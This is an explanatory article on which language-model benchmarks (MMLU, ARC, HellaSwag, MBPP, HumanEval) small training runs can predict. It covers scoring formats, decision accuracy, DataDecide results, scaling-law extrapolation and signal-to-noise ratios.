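# Which language-model benchmarks are predictable from small training runs, and why: MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, MBPP and HumanEval

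## What do these benchmarks measure, and what does it mean to predict them?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare finished models, and also much earlier, to decide how to build a model and especially what text to train it on. A data recipe is a way of selecting, filtering and mixing that text, which can include web pages, books and code. Training a large model on every candidate recipe would cost too much, so developers train small models instead, compare their benchmark scores, and hope that the best recipe at small scale is also the best at large scale.

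Small training runs predict scores on some benchmarks better than on others, as five widely used ones show. MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, while MBPP and HumanEval require a model to write short programs. ARC has two parts, Easy and Challenge, which are scored separately.

| Benchmark | Makers and year | Items usually scored | Task | Score from guessing |
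|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | UC Berkeley and three other universities, 2020 | about 14,000 | Exam questions in 57 subjects, four options | 25% |
| ARC-Easy | Allen Institute for AI, 2018 | 2,376 | School science questions, nearly always four options | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | Allen Institute for AI, 2018 | 1,172 | The same, minus questions that simple programs could answer | 25% |
| HellaSwag | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI, 2019 | 10,042 | Choosing the real continuation of a short text from four | 25% |
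| MBPP | Google Research, 2021 | 500 | Writing a short Python function that passes three tests | about 0% |
| HumanEval | OpenAI, 2021 | 164 | Completing a Python function from its description | about 0% |

### The multiple-choice tests

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is designed to measure how much a model has learned from its training text across many fields. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes 15,908 questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered them from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. One of the easier questions is how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the options. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. The paper estimates expert performance at about 89.8%,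 based partly on educated guesses about how well top exam-takers do.

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is a set of 7,787 science questions from standardized tests for pupils aged roughly 8 to 13. It is unrelated to the later ARC-AGI puzzles. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) ran two simple programs on the questions. One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that matched the question and one of the answers. The other measured whether words from the question and words from an answer appeared near each other more often than expected by chance. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy set.

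Two questions show how the Easy and Challenge sets differ. The question of which property of air a barometer measures went into the Easy set, because many sentences on the web link barometers with pressure. The question of which property of a mineral one can tell just by looking (its luster) went into the Challenge set, because no sentence in the collection stated the answer and "mineral" often appears near "hardness", one of the wrong options. The labels therefore describe whether two simple techniques from 2018 both failed on a question. They have little to do with grade level, since the mix of school grades is almost the same in both sets.

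*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of 70,000 items built from video captions and how-to articles. Each item has a short context and four endings, one of them real. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that keeps running away from its bath. In the real ending she gets the dog wet and it escapes again, and in one of the false endings she blow-dries its head. A language model wrote the false endings, and a procedure called adversarial filtering selected the ones that were hardest for a classifier to detect. Each round splits the data at random, trains a new classifier on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones, and replaces the false endings in the other part that the classifier easily identified. The rounds continue until the classifiers' accuracy stops falling. Human workers then removed false endings that sounded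 realistic. People scored 95.6% on the finished test, and BERT-Large, the best model the team tried, scored 47.3%.

### The programming tests

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) contains 974 tasks. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers with basic Python skills to write a short problem statement, a function that solves the problem, and three tests. A typical task is to write a function that finds the smallest missing number in a sorted list, so that 0, 1, 2, 6, 9, 11, 15 gives 3. The model's prompt includes the problem statement and the three tests. Some statements were vague or odd, and the team cleaned up 426 problems by hand. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the model's success rate was 63% with the original wording and 79% with the cleaned-up wording, so a substantial share of its failures on the original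 set came from how the problems were worded.

HumanEval is smaller and more carefully made. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote all 164 problems by hand. Their models had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which includes solutions to many existing puzzles. The model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, often with examples, and must write the rest. In one problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For 5, 8, 7, 1 the result is 12 (5 + 7), because Python counts positions from zero. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average.

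On both benchmarks a program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests. The standard score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. More generally, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Luck plays a part in any single attempt, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n of programs for each problem (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass, and average this quantity over the problems:

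$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn at random from the n all fail. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. If a model writes four programs for a problem and one passes, pass@1 is 1/4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 1/2. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 0.44 for pass@2, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

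The value of k matters a lot when comparing published scores. Codex, a GPT model that Chen and colleagues trained further on GitHub code, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Austin and colleagues report 59.6% for their largest model on MBPP, but they count a problem as solved if any of 80 attempts worked, so that score isn't comparable to pass@1. Small models often have a pass@1 of almost zero, which can hide real progress.

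### Old tests for new models

The strongest models of 2026 have little left to gain on most of these tests. According to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), frontier models routinely exceed 90% on MMLU, and the test no longer distinguishes the best ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score in the published results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, though it notes that developers can have other reasons for leaving a score out. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks.

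Medium-sized open models score nearly as high. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI and compares it with other models of roughly 24 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best scores in its comparisons are 97% on ARC, 90% on MMLU and 92% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. No model scored above 71% on MBPP+, the corresponding version of MBPP.

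Yet the same team kept all five benchmarks in the suite it used while developing its base models. A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained further to become an assistant. Developers compare data recipes on small models, which score well below the ceiling. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pythia-1B, an open base model with a billion parameters, scored 31% on MMLU, 31% on ARC-Challenge, 48% on HellaSwag and 63% on ARC-Easy. The risk for models like this is that their scores will be too low to distinguish from chance.

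### From probabilities to answers

A base model does not give answers as a person does. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole stretch of text, which is its likelihood. Long answers have tiny likelihoods, since every extra token multiplies in another number below one. Researchers therefore often take a logarithm and divide by the length of the answer. The result is bits-per-byte:

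$$\text{bits-per-byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question})}{\text{length of the correct answer in bytes}}$$

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates bits-per-byte with the dog example from HellaSwag. The real ending, "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again.", is 42 bytes long, one for each letter, space and punctuation mark. If a model gave this ending a probability of one in 4.4 trillion, or 2^−42, the negative base-2 logarithm would be 42 bits, or 1.0 bits-per-byte. A better model might give the ending a probability of one in two million, or about 2^−21, and get a lower value of 0.5. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the comparison fairer between models that split text into tokens differently.

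Multiple-choice tests can also be scored using likelihood. Gu and colleagues show the two common formats with an ARC-Easy question about what the Earth's core mainly consists of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The scorer puts each option after it in turn and takes the one with the highest likelihood as the model's answer.

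The cloze format needs a correction for length, or short answers would be chosen too often. For MMLU, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, Gu and colleagues divide the log-likelihood of each answer by its number of characters. For ARC-Challenge, whose answers contain more unusual words, they compare the likelihood of each answer after the question with its likelihood after only the word "Answer:". This measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, so answers aren't penalized for containing rare words. Neither correction makes the cloze format suitable for some questions, such as those with "none of the above" as an option.

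The two formats can give very different results on the same questions. Meta's Llama 3 8B has published ARC-Challenge scores of 78.6% in the letter format and 60.2% in the cloze format. Weak models show the opposite pattern, scoring near chance in the letter format but above chance in the cloze format. An ARC-Challenge score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which format was used.

### Why developers run small experiments

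Researchers predict benchmark scores from small training runs because large runs are expensive. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its first reasoning version, on a cluster of 1,024 high-end GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million at rental rates. Almost nobody could afford to repeat that for two dozen data recipes.

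The usual measure of cost is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A simple approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Bhagia and colleagues wanted to forecast the scores of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and just under 4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The sixteen small models from which they made the forecast took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP between them, or 3.2% of that.

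Training compute falls faster than model size, because developers usually cut the training text along with the model. If every model gets 100 tokens per parameter, then D = 100N and compute is 600N². A model with 150 million parameters therefore takes about 2% as much compute to train as one with a billion.

For a long time, hardly anyone could check whether small experiments lead to the right choice of recipe. A developer who prefers recipe A after some small runs trains one large model on A and never finds out what recipe B would have produced. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds (different random starting values and orders of the data), for a total of 1,050 models. Since every recipe was also used to train large models, one can count how often the recipe that did better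 in small models also did better in large ones.

### Two senses of "predictable"

Calling a benchmark predictable can mean either that small models rank training options in the right order or that researchers can use small models to forecast a large model's score. Researchers measure these two things differently, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

For the ordering, Magnusson and colleagues use decision accuracy. Take every possible pair of recipes A and B. Let y be a recipe's score at the large size, averaged over the three seeds, and let ŷ be the prediction from small models, which can simply be the small model's own score. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which both agree on the winner:

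$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{I}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}_A - \hat{y}_B) = \operatorname{sign}(y_A - y_B)\big]$$

Here P is the set of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 50% on average.

Consider four made-up recipes:

| Recipe | Small model's score | Large model's score |
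|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 42 |
| B | 29 | 40 |
| C | 28 | 41 |
| D | 27 | 39 |

Four recipes make six pairs. The same recipe wins with both the small and large models in every pair except B and C, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. This mistake is harmless to a developer looking for the single best recipe, who would pick A either way. If the one wrong pair had been A and B, decision accuracy would still be 83%, but the developer would have picked the wrong recipe. Decision accuracy also counts all pairs equally, whether the large models differ by one point or by ten.

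For the forecasting sense, the measure is prediction error, the difference between a large model's forecast score and its actual score. Absolute error is the size of that difference in points, |forecast − actual|. Relative error divides it by the actual score, so a forecast of 38% for a model that gets 40% has an absolute error of 2 points and a relative error of 5%. The forecast usually comes from a scaling law, a formula fitted to several small models that gives loss or score as a function of model size, data or compute.

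A set of predictions can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other, as the four recipes show. The small models' scores are poor forecasts, missing by almost 12 points on average, but they rank the recipes quite well. Now suppose that somebody fits a formula and forecasts 40.4, 40.6, 40.5 and 40.7 for A, B, C and D. Each forecast is off by less than 2 points, yet all six pairs are in the wrong order, so decision accuracy is zero. When recipes score close together, as serious candidates often do, forecasts with small errors can still lead to a bad choice.

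The small models can also be scored differently from the large one. The target metric is the large model's score that a developer cares about, and a proxy metric is a different score, measured on the small models, that stands in for it. Magnusson and colleagues try, among other proxies, the probability that small models assign to the correct answer, and check whether it ranks recipes in the same order as the large models' accuracy. They do the same for MBPP and HumanEval, where small models solve almost no problems but still differ in how much probability they assign to a correct program.

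A claim that a benchmark is predictable is incomplete without the proxy, the target, and the sizes of both the small models and the model being predicted. For the multiple-choice tests, Magnusson and colleagues chose cloze accuracy at a billion parameters as the target. Their MMLU results are therefore only indirect evidence about the letter-format score of a model many times that size, which is what most people mean by an MMLU score.

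## Which benchmarks rank training data correctly in small models?

When small models are scored by accuracy, ARC-Easy and MMLU rank data recipes most reliably. ARC-Challenge comes next, and HellaSwag helps little until the small models reach a certain size. MBPP and HumanEval are weak guides when the score is the share of problems solved. If researchers instead measure the likelihood of the correct answer, most recipes fall in the same order for small and large models on all of these benchmarks. The main evidence is DataDecide, a set of 1,050 models that Magnusson and colleagues trained.

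### Twenty-five recipes, 300 pairs

The 25 recipes cover choices that developers face. Some are well-known collections of web text, such as C4, Falcon RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, which all come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but are cleaned differently. Others start from Dolma 1.7, a mixed collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, and leave out the code, both the code and the mathematics, or the Reddit posts. Several apply a quality filter, such as keeping only the 10% or 20% of documents that a classifier rates highest. Three blend DCLM-Baseline with Dolma in different proportions.

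Each model trains on roughly 100 tokens per parameter, five times the ratio usually considered most efficient when only training compute is counted. Many developers train small models past that ratio because small models take less compute to run. Fixed formulas set the learning rate and batch size for each model size, so two models of the same size differ only in their data and random seed.

The correct ranking comes from the largest models, which have nominally one billion parameters. Magnusson and colleagues trained three of them to completion on every recipe and averaged the scores, because results from the same recipe can vary noticeably with the seed. For some recipes, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests. With that much variation, an average of three runs has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between two such averages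 has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If two recipes finish within a point of each other, their "correct" order is partly luck, so no method could get every pair right.

Twenty-five recipes make 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs. A decision accuracy of 80% means that the small models order 240 pairs correctly and 60 wrongly. As Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, point out, decision accuracy is a rescaled version of Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

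$$\tau = 2 \times \text{decision accuracy} - 1$$

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a τ of 0.6, and coin-tossing to zero.

The 300 pairs are not independent, since each recipe appears in 24 of them. If the small-model ranking has one recipe nine places too high and the rest in the correct order, nine pairs come out wrong and decision accuracy falls by 3 points. A gap of 2 or 3 points between two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

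### What 0.01% of the compute buys

The abstract of the DataDecide paper states that MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, MBPP and HumanEval become more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the large model's compute. The training settings in the paper make it possible to translate such percentages into models:

| Nominal size | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 1B model's compute |
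|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 3.7 million | 0.4 billion | 9 × 10^15 | 0.001% |
| 10M | 9.9 million | 1.0 billion | 6 × 10^16 | 0.008% |
| 60M | 57 million | 5.7 billion | 2 × 10^18 | 0.3% |
| 150M | 152 million | 15 billion | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.9% |
| 300M | 320 million | 30 billion | 5.8 × 10^19 | 8% |
| 530M | 530 million | 53 billion | 1.7 × 10^20 | 24% |
| 1B | 1.18 billion | 100 billion | 7.1 × 10^20 | 100% |

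Testing one recipe with 0.01% of a large model's compute means training a model of roughly 10 million parameters on a billion tokens. Testing all 25 recipes at this size takes about 0.2% of the compute needed to train one large model. With 150M-parameter models, it takes almost half the compute of one large model, which is still far less than training 25 of them.

The 80% claim holds when researchers score the small models by the likelihood of the correct answer, but with plain accuracy the benchmarks differ far more.

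### How much compute each test needs

Magnusson and colleagues scored all models on ten multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, the two parts of ARC, and HellaSwag. When they ranked recipes by the 150M models' average accuracy on the ten tests, they ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. This share, called decision accuracy, rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute raised it by a similar amount. For the same compute, fully training a small model and partly training a larger one gave similar decision accuracy.

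The individual tests varied widely:

- **ARC-Easy** ranked recipes consistently with five orders of magnitude (100,000 times) less compute than the large model, which corresponds to the 4M model.
- **MMLU** was also cheap to predict. In a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, Magnusson and colleagues call both MMLU and ARC-Easy highly predictable with four orders of magnitude less compute, or about the 10M model.
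- **HellaSwag** accuracy was uninformative up to a certain amount of compute. Beyond that threshold, decision accuracy climbed steadily.
- **SocialIQA**, which asks about everyday social situations, and **WinoGrande**, which asks which of two nouns fits a sentence, also had a threshold. SocialIQA remained difficult to predict at all sizes.
- **BoolQ**, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, was the worst. Only unfinished versions of the 1B models themselves ranked the recipes better than trivially.

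Small models do much better on HellaSwag than on MMLU. Pythia-1B, for example, is far above chance on HellaSwag but only slightly above it on MMLU. This doesn't necessarily make HellaSwag better for ranking training-data recipes, because a benchmark can rank recipes well even if all of them score near chance, provided the differences between recipes are large compared with the random variation in each score.

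Models can be too small to rank training data correctly. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) reused DataDecide's recipes for ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test. The setting that used the least compute was the 4M model after 87 million tokens, less than a quarter of its full training. Ranking the recipes by this model's accuracy put about 50% of pairs in the correct order, averaged over the two tests, which is no better than chance.

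Koh and colleagues ranked training data more accurately with models this size by changing what they measured. Their method, rBridge, measures the probability that the small model assigns to each token in a line of reasoning written by a much stronger model. Tokens to which the stronger model assigned high probability count for more. With proxy models of under 100 million parameters, they report a decision accuracy of 80.8%, and the usual scores needed at least 100 times as much compute as rBridge to reach a given accuracy.

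A newer method ranks training data even more accurately. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had Llama 3.3 70B write out reasoning for the test questions and fed the text to DataDecide's small models. Their best measure was how often the next token of the text was among the small model's five most likely tokens, with common tokens counting more than rare ones. With 4M models, it ordered over 85% of pairs correctly. Ranking by plain accuracy did as well only with more than 10% of the large model's compute, which requires a model bigger than the 300M one.

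That result is probably a little inflated. Patel and colleagues computed 80 measures and picked the best one when they already knew the correct ranking. The best of 80 will tend to do worse on a fresh set of recipes. They also predicted the average of all ten tests, so their figure can't show which individual benchmarks benefit.

### The benchmarks side by side

Heineman and colleagues evaluated DataDecide models on 30 benchmarks, including MBPP and HumanEval. The table compares benchmarks at a single small-model size, giving the share of recipe pairs that the 150M models rank in the same order as the 1B models. The middle column uses each benchmark's ordinary score: accuracy for the multiple-choice tests and pass@1 for the programming tests. The last column uses bits-per-byte.

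| Benchmark | Ordinary score at both sizes | Bits-per-byte at both sizes |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MBPP | 68.3% | 95.3% |

With the ordinary scores, the 150M models get 21 of the 300 pairs wrong on ARC-Easy, 77 on HellaSwag and 95 on MBPP. The MBPP and HumanEval figures are not very reliable, because models this small solve almost no programming problems. With bits-per-byte, all six benchmarks get between 92% and 96% of the pairs right, too close together to say which is best.

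Accuracy on BoolQ, WinoGrande and SocialIQA orders 47.7%, 49.7% and 55.0% of pairs correctly, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Bits-per-byte raises these figures to 62.3%, 75.0% and 80.0%. But it lowers decision accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.7% to 65.7% and barely changes it on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

The two columns measure different things. Heineman and colleagues' formula uses the same score for the small and large models, so the 95.3% for HellaSwag in the last column measures how well the small models' bits-per-byte predicts the order of the large models' bits-per-byte. Most developers want to know which recipe will give the highest HellaSwag accuracy, and the 95.3% doesn't measure how well small models predict that.

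How well small models predict the large models' accuracy also depends on how often bits-per-byte and accuracy agree in the large models. Suppose, for illustration, that the two metrics agree on 85% of pairs, and that small models correctly predict the large models' bits-per-byte ranking for 95%. The prediction of accuracy is wrong when either the metrics disagree or the bits-per-byte prediction is wrong, but not both, because two errors cancel out. If the two never happen on the same pair, the small models get 15% + 5% = 20% of pairs wrong. If they coincide as often as possible, the small models get 10% wrong. Decision accuracy for benchmark accuracy would then be between 80% and 90%, lower than the 95% for bits-per-byte.

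The figure of more than 80% from Magnusson and colleagues comes from using likelihood for the small models and accuracy for the large ones. It is lower than the numbers in the last column, but it concerns much smaller models and a slightly different measure of likelihood, so the two results can't be compared directly.

Each row also covers only one benchmark. ARC-Easy's 93% measures how well ARC-Easy scores in small models predict ARC-Easy scores in larger ones. The best recipe for ARC-Easy may not do well on HellaSwag or at programming.

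### When the curves cross

All of these results come from the simple method of ranking recipes at a single model size. This method can mislead because a recipe that leads at 150 million parameters may fall behind in larger models if another recipe improves faster with size.

Take two made-up recipes, P and Q. Let x be training compute as a multiple of what the 150M model uses, and suppose that their losses (lower is better) are

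$$L_P = 1.00\,x^{-0.05}, \qquad L_Q = 1.02\,x^{-0.06}$$

At 150M, x is 1 and P has the lower loss, 1.00 against 1.02 for Q. The curves cross when x reaches 1.02^100, or about 7.2, which corresponds to a model with roughly 400 million parameters if the number of tokens per parameter is constant. At 1B, x is about 52 and Q has the lower loss, 0.805 against 0.821. Ranking the pair at 150M therefore gives the wrong order for 1B, even without measurement error.

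The alternative is extrapolation. A developer trains models of several sizes on each recipe, fits a scaling law to each set and chooses the recipe with the best forecast. The standard version that Magnusson and colleagues tried has two steps:

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E, \qquad \text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

The first equation predicts the loss L on a benchmark from training compute C. As compute grows, the loss falls towards a floor, E. The second equation converts loss into accuracy along an S-shaped curve. The remaining letters are constants that the developer fits to the small models' results.

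The team compared eight variants. One dropped the floor term E, and another treated parameters and tokens separately instead of combining them into compute. Two predicted accuracy in a single step. Others ignored the first half of each training run when fitting the second equation, or added an artificial point at which zero loss gives perfect accuracy. None gave better decisions than ranking at a single model size with the same compute, though the best variants did equally well.

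Part of the reason is that a scaling law needs models of several sizes, and training them all takes more compute. Training every DataDecide size from 4M to 150M takes about 3.1% of the large model's compute per recipe, compared with 1.9% for the 150M model alone. With the same compute, a developer could instead train one model of about 190 million parameters per recipe and rank the recipes with those.

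Extrapolation is also sensitive to noise. In the example, P's lead shrinks from 0.044 at 60M to 0.020 at 150M, and the fit must capture this trend to predict the crossing. If random variation made the lead at 60M look like 0.024, the two curves would appear almost parallel and the fit would not predict the crossing. Similar errors can produce a false crossing between two recipes that never change places. The better variants' predictions of the 1B models' accuracy were off by about 3 points on average. An error shared by all recipes would not change their order, but errors that differ between recipes can easily reverse a close pair.

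If ranking recipes at 150M puts 80% of pairs in the same order as at 1B, at most 20% of pairs can have changed order between the two sizes, and some of those changes will be due to noise. Magnusson and colleagues conclude that crossing is relatively rare, but they also observe that the trends in their data cross often and say that real crossings are hard to tell from random variation. Both can be true if many of the crossings are between recipes that score almost the same at every size.

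*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes a system for cleaning web text, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from DataDecide: rankings from small models do not reliably carry over to larger ones. It explains that many datasets look better at 150M and worse at 1B because their losses fall at different rates. This does happen, but four out of five pairs of datasets keep their order, so the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion.

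Crossings may be more of a problem for some decisions than for others. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best filtering rate for its selection method changes predictably with scale. A developer who tunes that filter on small models will therefore be wrong in a consistent direction, and running more seeds won't help. The paper uses single-size experiments for quick comparisons and scaling laws to check that the rankings hold at other sizes. This check becomes more valuable as the gap between the experiments and the final model grows. DataDecide's step from 150M to 1B covers a factor of about 50 in compute, but the gap is often much larger for commercial models, which gives curves a wider range in which to cross.

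Better extrapolation methods might also change this conclusion. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on DataDecide's training runs to predict how a model's accuracy will develop. Given the first 20% of two runs, the network picked the one with the better final score 76.6% of the time. Scaling laws with an S-shaped curve were right 63.7% of the time, even though they were given the true loss at the end of training. Relying on a fixed curve therefore seems to be part of the problem. But this method needs the first fifth of each run it predicts, which for a 1B model takes ten times as much compute as training a 150M model to the end. The comparison also includes pairs of runs that differ in more than their data, so the 76.6% can't be compared with DataDecide's 80%.

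### The same settings for every recipe

A more basic objection is to the 1B ranking itself, since DataDecide trains all recipes with the same settings at each size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this is unrealistic because developers normally tune a large model's settings to suit its data. They think recipes should instead be compared with each at its own best settings.

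The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, matters most. Wang and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM and on a version of DCLM with more of the repeated text removed. At one common learning rate, training on the original gave lower loss and higher benchmark scores, but at a slightly higher rate, both results reversed.

They then compared 23 recipes of their own, tuning the large models separately for each one. Small models trained at standard learning rates ranked the recipes only moderately well by loss on held-out text, with a Spearman correlation below 0.75. (Spearman correlation is another measure of agreement between rankings, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.) When the team trained the small models at much lower rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. They argue that at low rates the result depends mainly on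 how closely the training text matches the test text, while higher rates bring in other effects that vary with the model and its settings.

DataDecide sets the learning rate by model size, from 0.014 for the 4M models to 0.0021 for the 1B models, and uses the same rate for every data recipe at a given size. Its decision accuracies therefore measure how well small models predict large ones when neither is tuned to the data. A developer who does tune the final model may see more recipes switch order between the small and large models. It is unknown whether tuning would also change the order of the benchmarks, with ARC-Easy and MMLU ahead of HellaSwag. Wang and colleagues' tests included ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, but not MMLU, MBPP or HumanEval.

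## Why do some benchmarks separate small models better than others?

A benchmark ranks data recipes reliably when the gaps between their scores are large compared with the random variation in each score. This explains much of the difference in reliability between, for example, ARC-Easy and MBPP, but it doesn't explain HellaSwag well. The size of the gaps depends partly on subject matter. Some popular filters for web text favor science and school knowledge, which raises ARC and MMLU scores considerably but barely raises HellaSwag scores.

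### Signal, noise and their ratio

A model's benchmark score goes up and down during training, even near the end. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Heineman and colleagues scored the last 30 checkpoints of 1B models on ARC-Challenge and found that accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 points. If two training recipes differ by half a point, the winner can depend on which checkpoint the developer scores.

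Their measure of signal is the largest gap between any two models' final scores, divided by the mean score of all the models:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}}$$

Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores at its last n checkpoints, divided by their mean:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar{s}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. Dividing by the mean lets us compare scores in different units, such as accuracy and bits-per-byte.

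Suppose four small models, each trained on a different recipe, score 30, 32, 33 and 35 on some test. The mean is 32.5 and the largest gap is 5, so the signal is 5/32.5, or 0.154. The last five checkpoints of one model score 33, 32, 33, 32.5 and 32. Their mean is also 32.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the noise is 0.5/32.5, or 0.0154, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 10. On a test with the same gaps but a standard deviation of 1.5, the ratio would be 3.3.

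The ratio matters most for recipes that score close together. If one recipe is truly one point better than another and each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. Assuming normally distributed variation, the worse recipe then scores higher about 8% of the time. If each score instead has a standard deviation of 1.5, this happens about 32% of the time.

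Scores vary not only between checkpoints but also with the random seeds that set a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Measuring seed variation requires extra training runs, so Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1B parameters to see whether checkpoint noise could be used to estimate it. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated strongly with the variation from initial weights (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86). A benchmark with noisy scores between checkpoints therefore tends to have noisy scores between seeds too.

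### How well the ratio predicts correct decisions

The study covers 30 benchmarks and, according to its abstract, 375 open-weight models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Heineman and colleagues tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicts decision accuracy by using models from 60M to 750M to predict how DataDecide's 25 recipes would rank at 1B. They calculated signal from the final scores of the 25 small models, and noise from each model's last five checkpoints, averaged over the 25 models.

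The ratio of signal to noise correlated with decision accuracy (R = 0.791) and accounted for about 63% of its variation, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with it. This result is for the OLMES tests, which include MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag but no programming tests. The correlation may be slightly too high, because the team compared about 20 measures of signal and kept the one that correlated best. But using the standard deviation of the models' scores instead of the largest gap worked almost as well.

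MMLU and CommonsenseQA show why both signal and noise matter. With 300M models, their signals are almost equal, at 0.054 and 0.056. But the noise is 0.004 on MMLU and 0.01 on CommonsenseQA, so MMLU's signal-to-noise ratio is more than twice as high. MMLU also ranks recipes much better.

Magnusson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They measured noise as the standard deviation across three training runs with different seeds, and spread as the standard deviation across recipes. Low noise helps MMLU separate small models, and a wide spread between recipes helps ARC-Easy do so.

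Some published ratios aren't comparable because they use another definition. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, divide a model's average score by its standard deviation across seeds, which gives HellaSwag a ratio of 608. This ratio measures how repeatable a score is, but not whether different models get different scores. A test on which every model scored almost exactly 25% would have a very high ratio but be useless for choosing between recipes.

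### Wide gaps and steady scores

Heineman and colleagues report these signal-to-noise ratios for DataDecide's 1B models:

| Benchmark | Ordinary score | Bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 |

A model's accuracy on HellaSwag barely changes from one checkpoint to the next, but the 25 recipes score close together. The recipes' scores are far apart on ARC-Challenge, where each model's accuracy also varies more between checkpoints.

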